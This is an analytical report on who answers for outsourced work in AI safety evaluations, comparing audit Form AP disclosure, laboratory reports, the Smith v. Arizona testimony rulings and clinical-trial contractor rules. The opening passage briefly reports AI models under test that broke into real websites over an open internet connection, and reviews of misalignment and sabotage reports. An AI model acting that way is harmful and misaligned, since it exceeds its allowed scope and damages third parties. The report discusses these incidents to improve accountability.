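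Semafor, citing a person familiar with the matter, reported in August that Irregular had cut off internet access for every model it tests until it had a better way to contain them. Irregular argues that this has a drawback, because real attackers use the internet. A low score in a sealed environment may understate how dangerous a model is, so a report that compares results from before and after the cutoff needs to mention the change.

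Contracts may also need to cover mistakes discovered later. *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary in the same trade publication, SC Media, suggests that customers should be able to ask an evaluator, months afterwards, whether their runs used a faulty setup. Every test would need to leave a record of the version that ran, its configuration, who approved it and what changed. This is a good idea, and developers should keep such records too. Anthropic overlooked a set of its own test sessions in July, and a complete register of runs would have made that less likely.

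Irregular has promised a white paper on best practice for running such tests, but gave no publication date when it announced the paper. OpenAI plans to contribute. A standard written by an evaluator and its customers would be more convincing if some of the critics, or the organisations that the models broke into, also contributed.

The most thorough outside check is METR's. Anthropic agreed to give METR wide-ranging access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. These terms are much better than those for METR's earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), for which METR saw only Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could also have vetoed that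 review's publication or redacted any part of it, although it made no redactions.

Access to Anthropic may not be enough to settle who was at fault, because the access it described covers only its own transcripts and staff. The best evidence of how the environment came to be online is probably in Irregular's configuration records and its engineers' memories. METR's report of 5 November on Anthropic is about how much AI has sped up the company's research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that it is separate from the investigation of the incidents. AISI also intends to have METR review its incident. METR (2026) reported in August that a first scan of its own tests of agents had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

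The legal consequences were still unclear when The Record looked into them in August. Neither Irregular nor its clients had said whether they had informed regulators, or whether any of the victims was considering a claim. California's lawsuit against OpenAI cites the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI treats as separate from Irregular's tests. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer who founded the security company ImmuniWeb, told SC Media that once a victim files a criminal complaint, prosecutors must investigate, and must bring charges if an offence is plausible, but prosecutors in the United States and England can decline a case. A civil claim may be more likely, but the victim would have to decide whether to sue the developer that trained the model and wrote the prompt, the firm that left the network open, or both.

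## How financial audits disclose the work of other firms

Financial auditors have long had to sign one opinion covering work by several parties. A listed company publishes accounts each year, and an outside accounting firm checks them and signs an opinion on whether they give a fair picture. Investors read the opinion as that firm's judgement, although the firm may have done only part of the checking.

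A large company may own subsidiaries in dozens of countries, each with its own language, tax law and records. Local accounting firms often check these subsidiaries, and many of these firms belong to the same international network as the firm that signs the audit report. The signing firm may also hire a specialist to value property or pension obligations, use the company's internal auditors for some of the tests, and use software to analyze the company's transactions.

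In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of listed companies, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves its rules. According to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on Improving the Transparency of Audits* (2016), PCAOB inspectors had seen audits in which the firm that signed the opinion did all the work, and extreme cases in which other firms did substantially all of it. Investors generally could not tell from the opinion which kind of audit had been done.

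### Answering for everything or dividing the duty

International and US standards both make the signing firm responsible for all of the audit work by default. They differ on whether the firm can opt out of that responsibility and on what it may tell investors about the other firms.

The international rule for auditing groups of companies is *International Standard on Auditing 600 (Revised)* (2022), or ISA 600, from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), whose standards many countries use. Under ISA 600, the partner who leads the audit "remains ultimately responsible, and therefore accountable" for meeting the standard. The local firms, called component auditors, are responsible for their own findings, but the lead partner or that partner's firm is responsible for the opinion. The signing firm may mention component auditors in its report only if a law requires it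 or if it needs to do so to explain why it could not get enough evidence about a subsidiary. When a law requires the mention, the report must state that the mention does not diminish the signing firm's responsibility.

To take responsibility for component auditors' work, the signing firm must be involved in it throughout the audit, judge whether those auditors are competent, and arrange more work if theirs is inadequate. Its files must be detailed enough for an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit to understand what each party did. It must also tell the client's board if its review raised concerns about the quality of a component auditor's work. A group audit therefore produces a detailed record of who did what, but investors cannot see it.

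In the US, the firm that signs an audit report, called the lead auditor, can either supervise another firm and answer for its work, or divide responsibility and leave the other firm to answer for its own part. Lead auditors do not often divide responsibility, according to CPA Practice Advisor (2022). The current rule on dividing responsibility, AS 1206, applies to audits of financial years ending on or after 15 December 2024. It replaced AS 1205 as part of a package intended to increase lead auditors' involvement in other firms' work, according to the Center for Audit Quality (2024).

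Under the PCAOB's *AS 1206*, a lead auditor that divides responsibility for an audit with another firm must name that firm in its report, refer to that firm's report, and state how much of the company the other firm audited, for example as a percentage of assets and revenue. In the PCAOB's model wording, the lead auditor writes that it "did not audit" the subsidiary and that its opinion on the subsidiary's amounts is "based solely on the report of Firm ABC". If the other firm's opinion contains a reservation, the lead auditor must mention it unless the matter is clearly trivial.

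A lead auditor that plans to divide responsibility with another firm must tell that firm in writing and get written confirmation that it is independent and licensed. The lead auditor must also establish that the firm knows the relevant rules, and make sure that someone tests how the subsidiary's accounts were combined with the rest, since both firms might otherwise miss a mistake there. If the lead auditor doubts the other firm's qualifications or work, it must do the work itself, qualify or withhold its opinion, or withdraw from the audit, rather than divide responsibility.

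AI developers have no comparable rule. Meta blamed Irregular for the open internet connection in its tests after the model had broken into a real website. An auditor in Meta's position could have left responsibility for that part of the work to the other firm only by agreeing on the division beforehand and disclosing it in the report. A requirement like the one to cover how accounts are combined would also have helped in the Irregular cases, where the prompt did not match the network.

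The size requirement is harder to copy in AI safety reports. Subsidiaries' assets and revenue can be expressed as shares of a group total, but the steps of a safety evaluation have no natural total. A developer could report how many tests another firm ran, but one biology trial might matter more to the release decision than 40 routine benchmarks.

### Form AP names other firms without dividing responsibility

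Since 2017, PCAOB Rule 3211 has required US audit firms to file a separate form for each audit of a listed company, disclosing who took part. The form is called Form AP, for "audit participants", and firms normally have 35 days to file it after the audit report first appears in a document filed with the SEC. The PCAOB publishes the forms in a searchable database.

The PCAOB's *Form AP* names the partner who led the audit and every other accounting firm that did at least 5% of the audit hours, with each firm's location and share of the hours. Firms below 5% appear only as a group, with their number and combined share. By ticking the box for other participants, the firm filing the form states that it is responsible for their work. A separate part covers firms with which it has divided responsibility.

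Suppose a US firm signs the audit of a manufacturer with subsidiaries in Germany, Brazil, Malaysia and Chile. The hours below are invented.

| Who did the work | Hours | Share of counted hours | What Form AP discloses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing firm's own staff | 6,500 | 65% | The firm and the lead partner |
| Data-processing contractor directed by the signing firm | 500 | 5% | Nothing; the hours count as the signing firm's |
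| German accounting firm | 1,800 | 18% | Name, location and share |
| Brazilian accounting firm | 700 | 7% | Name, location and share |
| Malaysian and Chilean accounting firms | 300 and 200 | 3% and 2% | "2 firms, 5%", without names |
| Outside valuation specialist | 600 | Not counted | Nothing |
| Client's internal auditors, assisting directly | 900 | Not counted | Nothing |
| Quality reviewer | 100 | Not counted | Nothing |

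The parties worked 11,600 hours in all, and the signing firm's own staff worked 56% of them. The form counts only 10,000 of those hours and lists 30% for other firms, so an investor would conclude that the signing firm did 70% of the audit. If the form counted everyone's hours, the valuation specialist would have 5.2% of the total, which is above the threshold for naming an accounting firm.

The signing firm may give ranges instead of exact shares. The German firm would then appear as "10% to less than 20%", and the Brazilian firm and the unnamed pair each as "5% to less than 10%". The investor could work out only that the signing firm's share was above 60% and no more than 80%.

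If the signing firm divided responsibility with the German firm, the total would exclude the German firm's hours, and the form would instead give the part that firm audited as a share of assets, revenue or a similar measure. The Brazilian firm's share of the hours would rise from 7% to 8.5%, although it had done no extra work.

Hours measure effort reasonably well, but not importance. The Chilean firm might spend its 200 hours on the subsidiary where managers are inventing sales. A safety report that ranked outside evaluators by time spent would have the same problem, since AISI needed only three days to produce some of the most useful findings on Claude Opus 4.6.

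### Hired specialists and internal auditors

The form doesn't list the valuation specialist because the signing firm hired it from outside. If the specialist were an employee, the 600 hours would count as the signing firm's. The PCAOB considered requiring firms to disclose participants that were not accounting firms, but most commenters on its 2015 proposal opposed the idea.

An auditor that relies on a specialist remains responsible for its opinion. Under the US standard AS 1210, it has to assess an outside specialist's skill and any relationship with the client that might affect objectivity, and then evaluate the specialist's work. The international standard, ISA 620, is similar but more restrictive about disclosure. An auditor giving a clean opinion may not refer to its expert's work unless a law requires it, and must then add that the reference does not reduce its responsibility. US auditors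 often mention specialists when they explain the hardest parts of an audit, using phrases such as "with the assistance of our valuation specialists", but seldom name them.

Internal auditors are a harder case because they work for the company under audit. Under both sets of standards, an outside auditor may use some of their work after assessing their competence and objectivity, but may not share responsibility with them. The US standard explicitly contrasts this with a lead auditor's ability to divide responsibility with another independent auditor.

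Form AP leaves out internal auditors who directly assist with the audit. This is odd, because investors might care more about 900 hours from the client's own staff than about 700 from a Brazilian accounting firm. In an AI safety report, the developer's own staff do most of the work, so the same omission would be much larger. An outside evaluator that relied on a developer's test results would need to disclose this prominently, as METR did when it listed the evidence behind its review of Anthropic's sabotage report.

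### Subcontractors in reports on service companies

Companies also outsource work such as payroll, and the provider's mistakes can end up in the client's accounts. A payroll company usually hires one auditor to examine its controls and shares the report with clients, rather than letting every client's auditor inspect its systems. In the United States, these are called System and Organization Controls (SOC) reports, and they follow a framework set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants.

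The payroll company may itself depend on a subcontractor, such as a cloud provider that stores the data. There are two ways to deal with this:

- **Inclusive method.** The report covers the cloud provider's relevant controls as well as the payroll company's, and the auditor tests both. The cloud provider has to cooperate and make its own written statement about its controls.
- **Carve-out method.** The report describes what the cloud provider does but leaves its controls out of the examination. It lists the controls that the payroll company assumes the provider has in place, and covers how the payroll company monitors the provider.

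Carve-out reports are more practical when the subcontractor is a large cloud provider that will not open its data centres to each customer's auditor. But the reader then has to get the provider's own report and check that it covers the same period and the controls assumed in the carve-out report. A reader who skips this step may think that someone has tested the whole system.

The list of assumptions is the most useful part for AI safety reports. A carve-out account of the Irregular tests would have included a line such as "Anthropic assumes that Irregular's environment has no internet access". That line would have shown both companies that the test depended on something at least one of them needed to check, though it would not have closed the connection. An inclusive report would have required somebody to test the connection before signing.

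### Software and AI in the audit

Auditors use software to search whole sets of transactions for unusual entries, where staff once checked samples. Some now use generative AI to summarise documents and draft parts of their working papers. The international standard on managing an audit, ISA 220 (Revised), makes the lead partner responsible for how the team uses such technology. Its accompanying guidance warns about automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output even when other evidence contradicts it.

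In 2024 the PCAOB amended its standards to cover technology-assisted analysis of electronic data. The changes apply to audits of financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so for most companies they first apply to the audit of the 2026 accounts. They are not specific to AI, but they cover, among other things, how an auditor should follow up items that software flags and check that electronic information is reliable. In a 2024 staff update on generative AI, the PCAOB reported that audit firms expected people to supervise and review AI-assisted work as they would any other work, and to remain responsible for it.

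The UK's Financial Reporting Council published guidance on AI in audits in June 2025, including advice on documentation. It also reviewed the automated tools of the six largest firms and found that the firms generally did not monitor how the tools affected audit quality. AI developers who do not measure their automated graders' errors have the same weakness.

These rules and guidance cover how auditors work and what they record, but they do not require the firm to tell investors which AI model it used or for what. Form AP would not reveal this either, because software has no hours to report. In the invented example, suppose an AI tool replaced 2,000 of the signing firm's 7,000 counted hours. The total would fall to 8,000, and the German firm's share would rise from 18% to 22.5%, making its role look more important although its work had not changed. The form would not show that software had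 done a fifth of the original work.

An hours-based disclosure would be worse still for AI safety reports, in which a model may grade every output.

### Wrong and missing forms

The PCAOB's *Audit Focus* (2025), a staff note aimed mainly at auditors of smaller companies, lists common mistakes on Form AP, including misreporting whether another firm reached 5% of the audit hours, what its share was, and how many firms fell below the threshold. A firm must file an amended form if the original was wrong or incomplete when filed, but not merely because actual hours differed from a reasonable estimate. AI developers could sensibly adopt this rule for system cards that cite a faulty benchmark.

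Most of the penalties have been for forms that firms filed late or not at all. The PCAOB (2022) sanctioned four firms after a sweep, in which it collects information from several firms at once, and it fined three firms a total of $145,000 after another sweep. In December 2025, the PCAOB (2025) announced that Beckles & Co. had not filed forms for nine audits until staff contacted it. According to Accounting Today's *PCAOB penalizes firm for failing to disclose who worked on audits*, the fine was $35,000, which is less than $4,000 per form.

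In a more serious case from the same week, the PCAOB (2025) fined TPS Thayer, a US firm, $100,000 over five audits of two companies based in China. An accounting firm in China that was not registered with the PCAOB played a substantial role in all five, and TPS Thayer neither reasonably supervised that firm's work nor properly disclosed that firm's role. The law firm King & Spalding notes that the unregistered firm worked more than 20% of the hours in each audit. Investors and the clients' audit committees therefore lacked the information that Form AP is meant to give them. The fine also covered poor planning and supervision, so we cannot tell how much of it was for the disclosure failure.

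### Does naming others weaken the signer's duty?

The PCAOB took more than six years to agree on Form AP, with four rounds of public comment and 184 letters. Investors wanted the names so they could look up a firm's inspection results and disciplinary record, and use them when voting on whether to keep the auditor. They also wanted to know how much work happened in countries where the PCAOB could not inspect. The PCAOB had found some firms giving large roles to others that lacked the necessary expertise, and it hoped that publicity would make signing firms choose their partners and other firms more carefully.

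Many accounting firms replied that partners were already accountable through internal reviews, regulators and lawsuits. Critics of naming other firms argued that the information would not be useful to investors and could confuse them about how much responsibility the signing firm had accepted.

It was reasonable to worry that naming other auditors would confuse readers. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1205*, a reference to another auditor in a US audit report had signaled divided responsibility, and a firm that accepted full responsibility was not supposed to mention the other auditor. A reader who knew this convention would naturally assume that the signing firm was not responsible for the work of an auditor it named. To prevent this misreading, the PCAOB requires a firm that chooses to name other participants in the audit report, as well as on Form AP, to state in the report that it is responsible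 for their work.

The best evidence of a reaction to such disclosures comes from before Form AP. Dee, Lulseged and Zhang (2015), in *Who Did the Audit?*, studied companies whose investors learned from an earlier PCAOB form that other firms had played a substantial part in the audit. Share prices fell on the news, and investors afterwards reacted less strongly to the companies' earnings. The study also found signs that these audits were of lower quality, so investors may have been right to trust them less, and their reaction is not clear support for the critics.

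Investors seem to have paid much less attention to Form AP. *Do Investors Care Who Did the Audit?* (Doxey, Lawson, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) found little sign that investors traded on the filings. That weakens both the fear that disclosing names would alarm the market and the claim that investors badly needed them. The Form AP database could still be useful to regulators and audit committees, whose use of it would not show up in share prices.

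Audit quality did not clearly change either. *What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li, Stein and colleagues, 2019) compared US audits before and after the rule, using several control groups, and found little evidence of an effect in the first year. The study examined naming partners, so it offers only indirect evidence about naming firms. In Britain, where partners must sign the report personally, *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (Carcello and Li, 2013) found that audit quality and fees both rose after the requirement began. Signing a report may make partners more careful than being named in a database does, but other changes in British auditing at the time could explain part of the improvement.

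None of these four studies asked readers whom they thought was responsible, so the fear of confusion remains mostly untested. The results do suggest that naming other participants, with a clear statement that the signer still answers for their work, did no obvious harm to audits.

Legal liability affected where the names went. Under US securities law, a person named in the documents for a share offering may have to give formal consent, which can expose that person to lawsuits. Some commenters feared this would happen if names appeared in the audit report, which is the main reason the PCAOB moved them to a separate form. Investors regarded this as second best. In AI safety reports, where a developer names a contractor may similarly affect whether someone can sue the contractor, so lawyers may resist a list in the system card but accept the same list in an appendix or a register.

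Some commenters also worried that partners might face threats if they were named. The PCAOB refused to make an exception, noting that companies already had to name their executives and directors and that there was no sign of greater risk to them. The safety concern is stronger for a biologist who writes test questions about pathogens than for an accountant. But Form AP names only one individual, the lead partner, and otherwise names firms. A safety report could likewise name the officer who approved it and the firms that did the work, without naming the biologists.

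## How laboratory reports identify subcontracted tests and analysts

Laboratories that test things like drinking water and seized drugs have to record who did the work, although most of the names stay in their files. If a result becomes evidence in a criminal trial, the person who produced it may have to explain it in court.

### What an accredited laboratory has to disclose

ISO/IEC 17025:2017 is the main international standard for these laboratories. It is meant to promote "confidence in the operation of laboratories", according to LIMSWiki's *How ISO/IEC 17025 affects and benefits laboratories*. To be accredited, a laboratory must satisfy an outside body that it follows the standard.

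Under the ISO/IEC 17025 standard, a laboratory must review and authorise each report before issuing it, according to the *ISO/IEC 17025 Crosswalk* (2018), a checklist from NIST, the US standards agency. According to *7.8.2 Common Requirements for Reports (Test, Calibration, or Sampling)*, an unofficial guide to the standard, the report must identify who authorised it and mark any results that came from an external provider, such as another laboratory. The report doesn't have to name the provider or the people who did the tests. However, the customer must approve the use of an external provider in advance, and the laboratory's internal records must show who carried out each activity and who checked it.

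The laboratory that issues a report is responsible for everything in it except what the customer supplied. Suppose a school sends a bottle of tap water to a laboratory, which measures the lead itself and sends part of the water to another laboratory to test for pesticides. The invented report below shows who is responsible for each line.

| Line of the report | Entry | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
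| Sample | One litre of tap water, received 3 March | Laboratory |
| Source of the water | "Kitchen tap (information supplied by the customer)" | School |
| Lead | 4 micrograms per litre | Laboratory |
| Pesticides | None detected ("result from an external provider") | Laboratory |
| Scope | "Results apply to the sample as received" | Laboratory |
| Authorised by | The technical manager, by name | Laboratory |

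The laboratory's files show that one chemist measured the lead on 4 March and that a colleague checked the calculation the next day. If the lead figure is wrong, the laboratory knows whom to ask. If the pesticide result is wrong, the school complains to the laboratory that issued the report, which then has to raise it with the provider that ran the test. The laboratory is not at fault if the school's caretaker filled the bottle from the wrong tap.

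The laboratory is solely responsible for the report, as the signing auditor is in an international group audit, but the customer can see which results came from outside the laboratory. This rule seems better suited to AI safety reports than the audit rule, because it tells readers who did the work while keeping the signer responsible for it.

Outside evaluators of AI models would also benefit from the exception for what the customer supplied. SecureBio can take responsibility for its scores on GPT-6.2 Astra, but only OpenAI, which supplied the variants, can take responsibility for whether a tested variant is the same as the released model. It would be useful for such a report to state that "results apply to the model as received."

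### The analyst who left before the trial

In December 2019, police in Arizona found Jason Smith in a shed with what looked like a large quantity of drugs. Elizabeth Rast, an analyst at the state crime laboratory, tested eight items, typed notes and signed a report. By the time of the trial she had left the laboratory for unexplained reasons. Three weeks before the trial, prosecutors replaced her with Greggory Longoni, an analyst from the same laboratory who had played no part in the case. They told the court that he would give an "independent opinion" and that he was "expected to have the same conclusion". Longoni reached the same conclusion, and the jury convicted Smith.

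The Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution gives criminal defendants the right to confront "the witnesses against" them. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the US Supreme Court considered whether the state could have one analyst, Longoni, tell the jury what another, Rast, had written about her tests. The right does not apply to civil lawsuits or system cards, but readers of safety reports, like the justices, have to work out how much one person can say about a test that someone else did.

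Under *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), the right covers an absent person's statement if it is both hearsay and "testimonial". A statement is hearsay if the prosecution offers it to prove that what it asserts is true. It is testimonial, roughly, if its main purpose was to provide evidence for a prosecution. Even if a judge considers such a statement reliable, the prosecution can use it only if the person who made it is unavailable and the defendant has already had a chance to cross-examine them.

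The Court applied this rule to laboratories in *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009). Prosecutors had submitted sworn certificates stating that a powder was cocaine, without calling the analysts who signed them to testify. The Court rejected Massachusetts's argument that neutral scientific testing deserved a different rule, because analysts can make mistakes or manipulate results, and a defendant might want to ask which tests they ran and whether they had the skill to interpret them.

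In *Bullcoming v. New Mexico* (2011), prosecutors called a substitute for the analyst who had measured the driver's blood alcohol. The laboratory had put the original analyst on unpaid leave. The substitute had similar qualifications and understood the type of test, but he could not tell the jury what his colleague had seen or done during this test, or whether the leave had anything to do with misconduct. The Court ruled that the defendant had a right to question the analyst who had certified the result.

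A year later, in *Williams v. Illinois*, the justices could not agree on a rule. A police analyst had testified that a DNA profile from a private laboratory matched the defendant's. Four justices accepted that the laboratory's finding was not hearsay because she had mentioned it only to explain the basis of her own opinion. Five rejected this argument, but one of them thought the private report was too informal to be testimonial, so Williams lost. Lower courts then split over which view to follow.

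Arizona relied on the same argument in *Smith*, and this time a majority rejected it. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that if an expert repeats someone's statement to support an opinion, and the statement supports that opinion only if it is true, the prosecution is offering the statement for its truth. Longoni's opinion that an item was marijuana had support only if Rast had run the tests she described. Seven justices agreed on this point. The other two, Samuel Alito and John Roberts, agreed only that the Arizona court's judgment should be set aside.

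### Explaining a test or vouching for its paperwork

The prosecutor asked Longoni whether there had been a "blank", a run with no sample in the machine, done to show that the equipment is clean. Longoni replied, "According to the notes, yes." Longoni could confirm only that the notes recorded a blank. Rast could have described how she ran it, and a defence lawyer could have asked her whether she ever skipped that step.

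The Court noted that he could still describe from personal knowledge how the laboratory normally worked, or say what would follow if certain facts were true, provided that the state proved those facts separately. He could also have tested the drugs again. Sharp (2026), in *Smith v. Arizona and the Problem of Teams*, considers a new test by the testifying witness the safest option for prosecutors, and cites a federal judge in Ohio who allowed it.

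The difference matters most when the paperwork is false. Sharp mentions a Massachusetts chemist who routinely falsified results, leading to the dismissal of close to 20,000 drug cases. A colleague who reviewed that chemist's files might well have found every required step recorded.

The executive who signs a system card is usually in Longoni's position. They can explain the company's procedures and confirm that a contractor's report exists, but probably cannot say whether anyone tested the network connection before the model ran. The developer should know who can answer such questions about each step, even if the card names only a firm.

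### What the Court left open

The Court left the Arizona courts to decide whether Rast's notes were testimonial. It suggested that some laboratory records might not be, because analysts write them for internal quality control, as reminders to themselves or to meet accreditation requirements. Accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025 requires records of who did what, so prosecutors could be able to use the records that best identify the analyst without calling her to testify. This exception seems unlikely to cover Rast's notes, because the state's request for testing had named Smith, listed the charges and mentioned that the court had set a trial.

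Alito called the decision a "needless, unwarranted, and crippling wound on modern evidence law". He argued that experts have always relied on facts that others established and that no chemist personally verifies everything in the textbooks. The majority answered in a footnote that books and scientific studies will rarely cause a problem because their authors do not write them as evidence for a trial. The distinction is sensible, but it depends on the meaning of "testimonial", which the Court had just declined to settle.

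### When the test is the work of a team

Rast did all the testing in *Smith* herself, but in many laboratories each person does one stage. Sharp cites estimates that 14 to 30 people may work on the evidence in a single case. State courts have disagreed about which of these people must testify.

In *State v. Hale*, two analysts interpreted DNA results and wrote the reports without ever having been in the laboratory that did the testing. An Ohio appeals court ruled that the defendant had a right to question the people who handled the samples. In *State v. Shea*, a Minnesota court allowed testimony from a reviewer who had independently examined machine-generated DNA profiles. Sharp argues that reviewing a colleague's results cannot show whether the colleague followed the procedure. That seems right, but the Minnesota reviewer could explain her own reading of the profiles. The better approach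 is to limit each witness's testimony to the step that witness performed.

Courts have also disagreed about "raw data". In *Gourley v. State*, a Texas court let an analyst draw conclusions from an absent colleague's data, which it treated as non-testimonial. In *People v. Peterson*, a Michigan court sent a similar case back because it could not tell what the parties meant by the term. AI developers should also be careful with the term, since a "raw" score may already include a grader's judgment and somebody's decision to discard failed runs.

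Other courts have applied *Smith* more firmly. *Maine Supreme Judicial Court Vacates Conviction Based on Confrontation Clause* (Ankney, 2025) reports that Maine's highest court vacated a drug-trafficking conviction because a toxicologist had testified about other people's tests. *SJC curtails substitution of forensic expert witnesses* (2025) reports that Massachusetts' highest court restricted substitute experts in September 2025. In *State v. Kerr* (2025), an Arizona analyst testified that she sometimes "jump[s] in the middle" of a colleague's work. The Arizona Court of Appeals noted that this might well raise a new issue, but the state had not argued the point.

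Calling a whole team to court would be expensive for laboratories that already have backlogs. Defendants can agree to accept an absent analyst's evidence, and often do in routine drug cases. Safety reports avoid this problem because a developer can list the people or firms behind each step without requiring them to appear in person.

### Output with no human author

Courts generally hold that a machine cannot make a hearsay statement, because hearsay rules apply only to statements by people. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court ruled that a Google Earth marker showing where border agents had arrested the defendant was not hearsay, because the program had placed it automatically from the coordinates. A marker that a person had placed and labelled by hand would have been hearsay. In *State v. Lester* (2025), North Carolina's Supreme Court similarly described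 computer-generated data as "the machine's work alone".

People still decide what goes into the machine, and Sharp points out that a defendant might reasonably question what an absent analyst entered. This concern applies even more to an AI grader, because its verdict depends on a prompt and rubric that somebody wrote. Calling the verdict machine-generated is accurate, but it leaves out the person who wrote the rubric, who could explain why partial help counted as a refusal.

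A lawyer cannot usefully cross-examine an AI grader, because its explanation of a score would be new text that may not describe how it reached the score. The nearest equivalent is to run the grader again. ISO/IEC 17025 requires records detailed enough for someone to repeat a test under conditions as close as possible to the original. For an AI grader, that means keeping the exact model version, prompt, settings and transcripts. If the developer has withdrawn the model, nobody can repeat the grading, even with good records.

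### Proposed Rule 707

If machine output isn't hearsay, courts need another way to keep out unreliable output. US evidence rules already require a human expert who relies on an AI tool to show that the tool is reliable. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, argues that the rules leave a gap when the witness is not an expert. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) quotes him as saying that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT "concluded that the defendant was the perpetrator".

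Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 was an attempt to close part of this gap. It covered machine-generated evidence that a party offered without an expert witness, if the same evidence from a person would count as expert testimony. The evidence would have had to meet Rule 702's reliability tests for experts, which require it to help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts and use reliable methods that fit the case. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* gives the example of an AI diagnostic report in a malpractice case. The proposal exempted simple instruments such as thermometers.

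The judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting. The department later warned of "profound and non-salutary impacts on litigation", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. A trial lawyers' association thought the rule could cover ordinary surveillance footage and location data. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, suggested covering "computer-generated conclusions" instead. That would meet much of the association's objection, since a video recording is not a conclusion, but it would not meet the other main complaint, that poorer litigants could not afford experts to analyse complex AI systems.

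Critics of the rule noted that it would have applied when no expert was testifying, so it was unclear whom the other side could question about the system's reliability. A developer could pass the Rule 702 tests on paper and still have nobody in court who understood how the grader worked.

The advisory committee decided in May 2026 not to advance proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707, and in June the committee above it sent the rule back for revision and further study. Any version is now more than three years from taking effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results* (Overley, 2026) reports that the advisers also planned a symposium and were reviewing a survey of nearly 1,000 judges about AI.

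## How clinical trials and medical papers assign duties and credit

Under US law, a drug company that hires a contractor to run part of a clinical trial can transfer some of its legal duties to that contractor. The medical papers that report such trials follow a separate system, in which journals ask authors to accept responsibility and state what each of them did.

### Which duties a contractor takes on

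The sponsor of a drug trial is the company that starts it and takes responsibility for it. Doctors called investigators enrol patients and give them the drug. The sponsor has to choose qualified investigators, monitor their work, and tell them and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about significant new risks. Sponsors often pay a contract research organisation, which US regulations define as an independent contractor that takes on one or more of the sponsor's obligations, such as designing the study or monitoring the investigators.

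Under US regulation 21 CFR 312.52 (eCFR, *Investigational New Drug Application*), a sponsor may transfer any or all of its obligations to a contractor in writing. If the sponsor transfers only some, the document must describe each one transferred, and any obligation it doesn't describe stays with the sponsor. The FDA can take the same action against a contractor that neglects an obligation it has accepted as it could against a sponsor.

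Suppose a contract makes a contractor responsible for visiting clinics and checking patients' records, but does not mention reporting side effects to the FDA. The FDA can act against the contractor if it makes up visits. But if nobody reports a dangerous side effect, the sponsor is at fault, even if each company thought the other was reporting it.

Under a default like this, the developer would have had to ensure that the prompt matched the network in the Irregular tests, unless its contract gave Irregular that duty. Unclear contracts cause trouble in drug trials too. In Outsourcing-Pharma's *Sponsors and CROs both have key role in quality; FDA* (2011), the FDA's Ann Meeker O'Connell traced some sponsors' problems to "a lack of clarity in the transfer of obligations".

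Under FDA rules, the sponsor must also name the contractor in its application to run the trial and list the obligations it has transferred. The regulator therefore knows before the trial starts which company to hold responsible for each obligation.

The main international standard is E6, the good clinical practice guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation, a body of drug regulators and industry groups. Its third revision, E6(R3), became final in January 2025. Most of it took effect in the European Union that July, and an annex on newer trial designs will follow in January 2027 (European Medicines Agency, *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice*, 2026). The FDA released its final version in September 2025 (Galio, *ICH E6(R3) Unpacked*, 2026).

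Under E6(R3), a sponsor may transfer any of its activities to a contractor, but the sponsor keeps "ultimate responsibility" for them. The sponsor must judge whether the contractor is suitable and oversee its important work, including anything the contractor passes to a subcontractor. If a trial has several sponsors and their agreement does not assign a responsibility, all of them have it.

Under both rules, the sponsor remains responsible for unlisted work. For listed work, the US regulation lets the sponsor transfer the obligation itself, which resembles divided responsibility in an audit, while E6(R3) lets it transfer only the work. The difference may be smaller in practice, because the FDA can still fault a sponsor for failing to supervise a contractor, as it did over the antibiotic Ketek.

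### Study 3014

The drug company Aventis ran study 3014 to collect safety data on Ketek (telithromycin) and planned to enroll 24,000 patients in ordinary medical practices. It hired a contract research organisation, PPD, to monitor the investigators. Copernicus Group, a commercial ethics board, was responsible for protecting the patients.

Anne Kirkman Campbell, a doctor with a solo practice in rural Alabama, enrolled 407 patients in three months, more than any other investigator. She had never worked on an FDA-regulated study. At $400 a patient, she would have earned about $163,000. The protocol recommended no more than 50 patients per site, but in December 2001 Aventis told PPD that sites could enrol up to 500.

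PPD's monitors first visited in November 2001 and saw that the study coordinator, rather than the patients, had dated several consent forms. In January, an Aventis auditor found more problems with the forms. According to the FDA's *Warning Letter* (2007), PPD told Aventis in February that blood results from the site were so uniform that they might have come from one sample. On many days Kirkman Campbell had also enrolled 10 to 15 or more patients "only seconds to one minute apart". PPD later found that she had reported no side effects for her first 360 patients.

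PPD asked for a conference call, which took place on 4 March 2002. Aventis agreed to have a statistician calculate how likely the matching blood results were to occur by chance. He could not decide what counted as a match, so he compared the variation in results at Kirkman Campbell's site with the variation at the two sites with the next-highest enrollment. Her results were more consistent than expected, but so were those at one of the other two sites, and he concluded that a systematic pattern was unlikely. PPD's own analysis of nine other sites suggested that this other site might have the same problem as Kirkman Campbell's. The FDA found no evidence that Aventis looked into this. A suspicious site is a poor baseline for judging another suspicious site, for the same reason that a related model is a poor check on an automated grader.

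Aventis included Kirkman Campbell's data in the study it submitted to the FDA in July 2002. Three months later, a routine FDA inspection raised the possibility that she had invented patients. She later pleaded guilty to mail fraud over one fictitious patient, and a court sentenced her to 57 months in prison.

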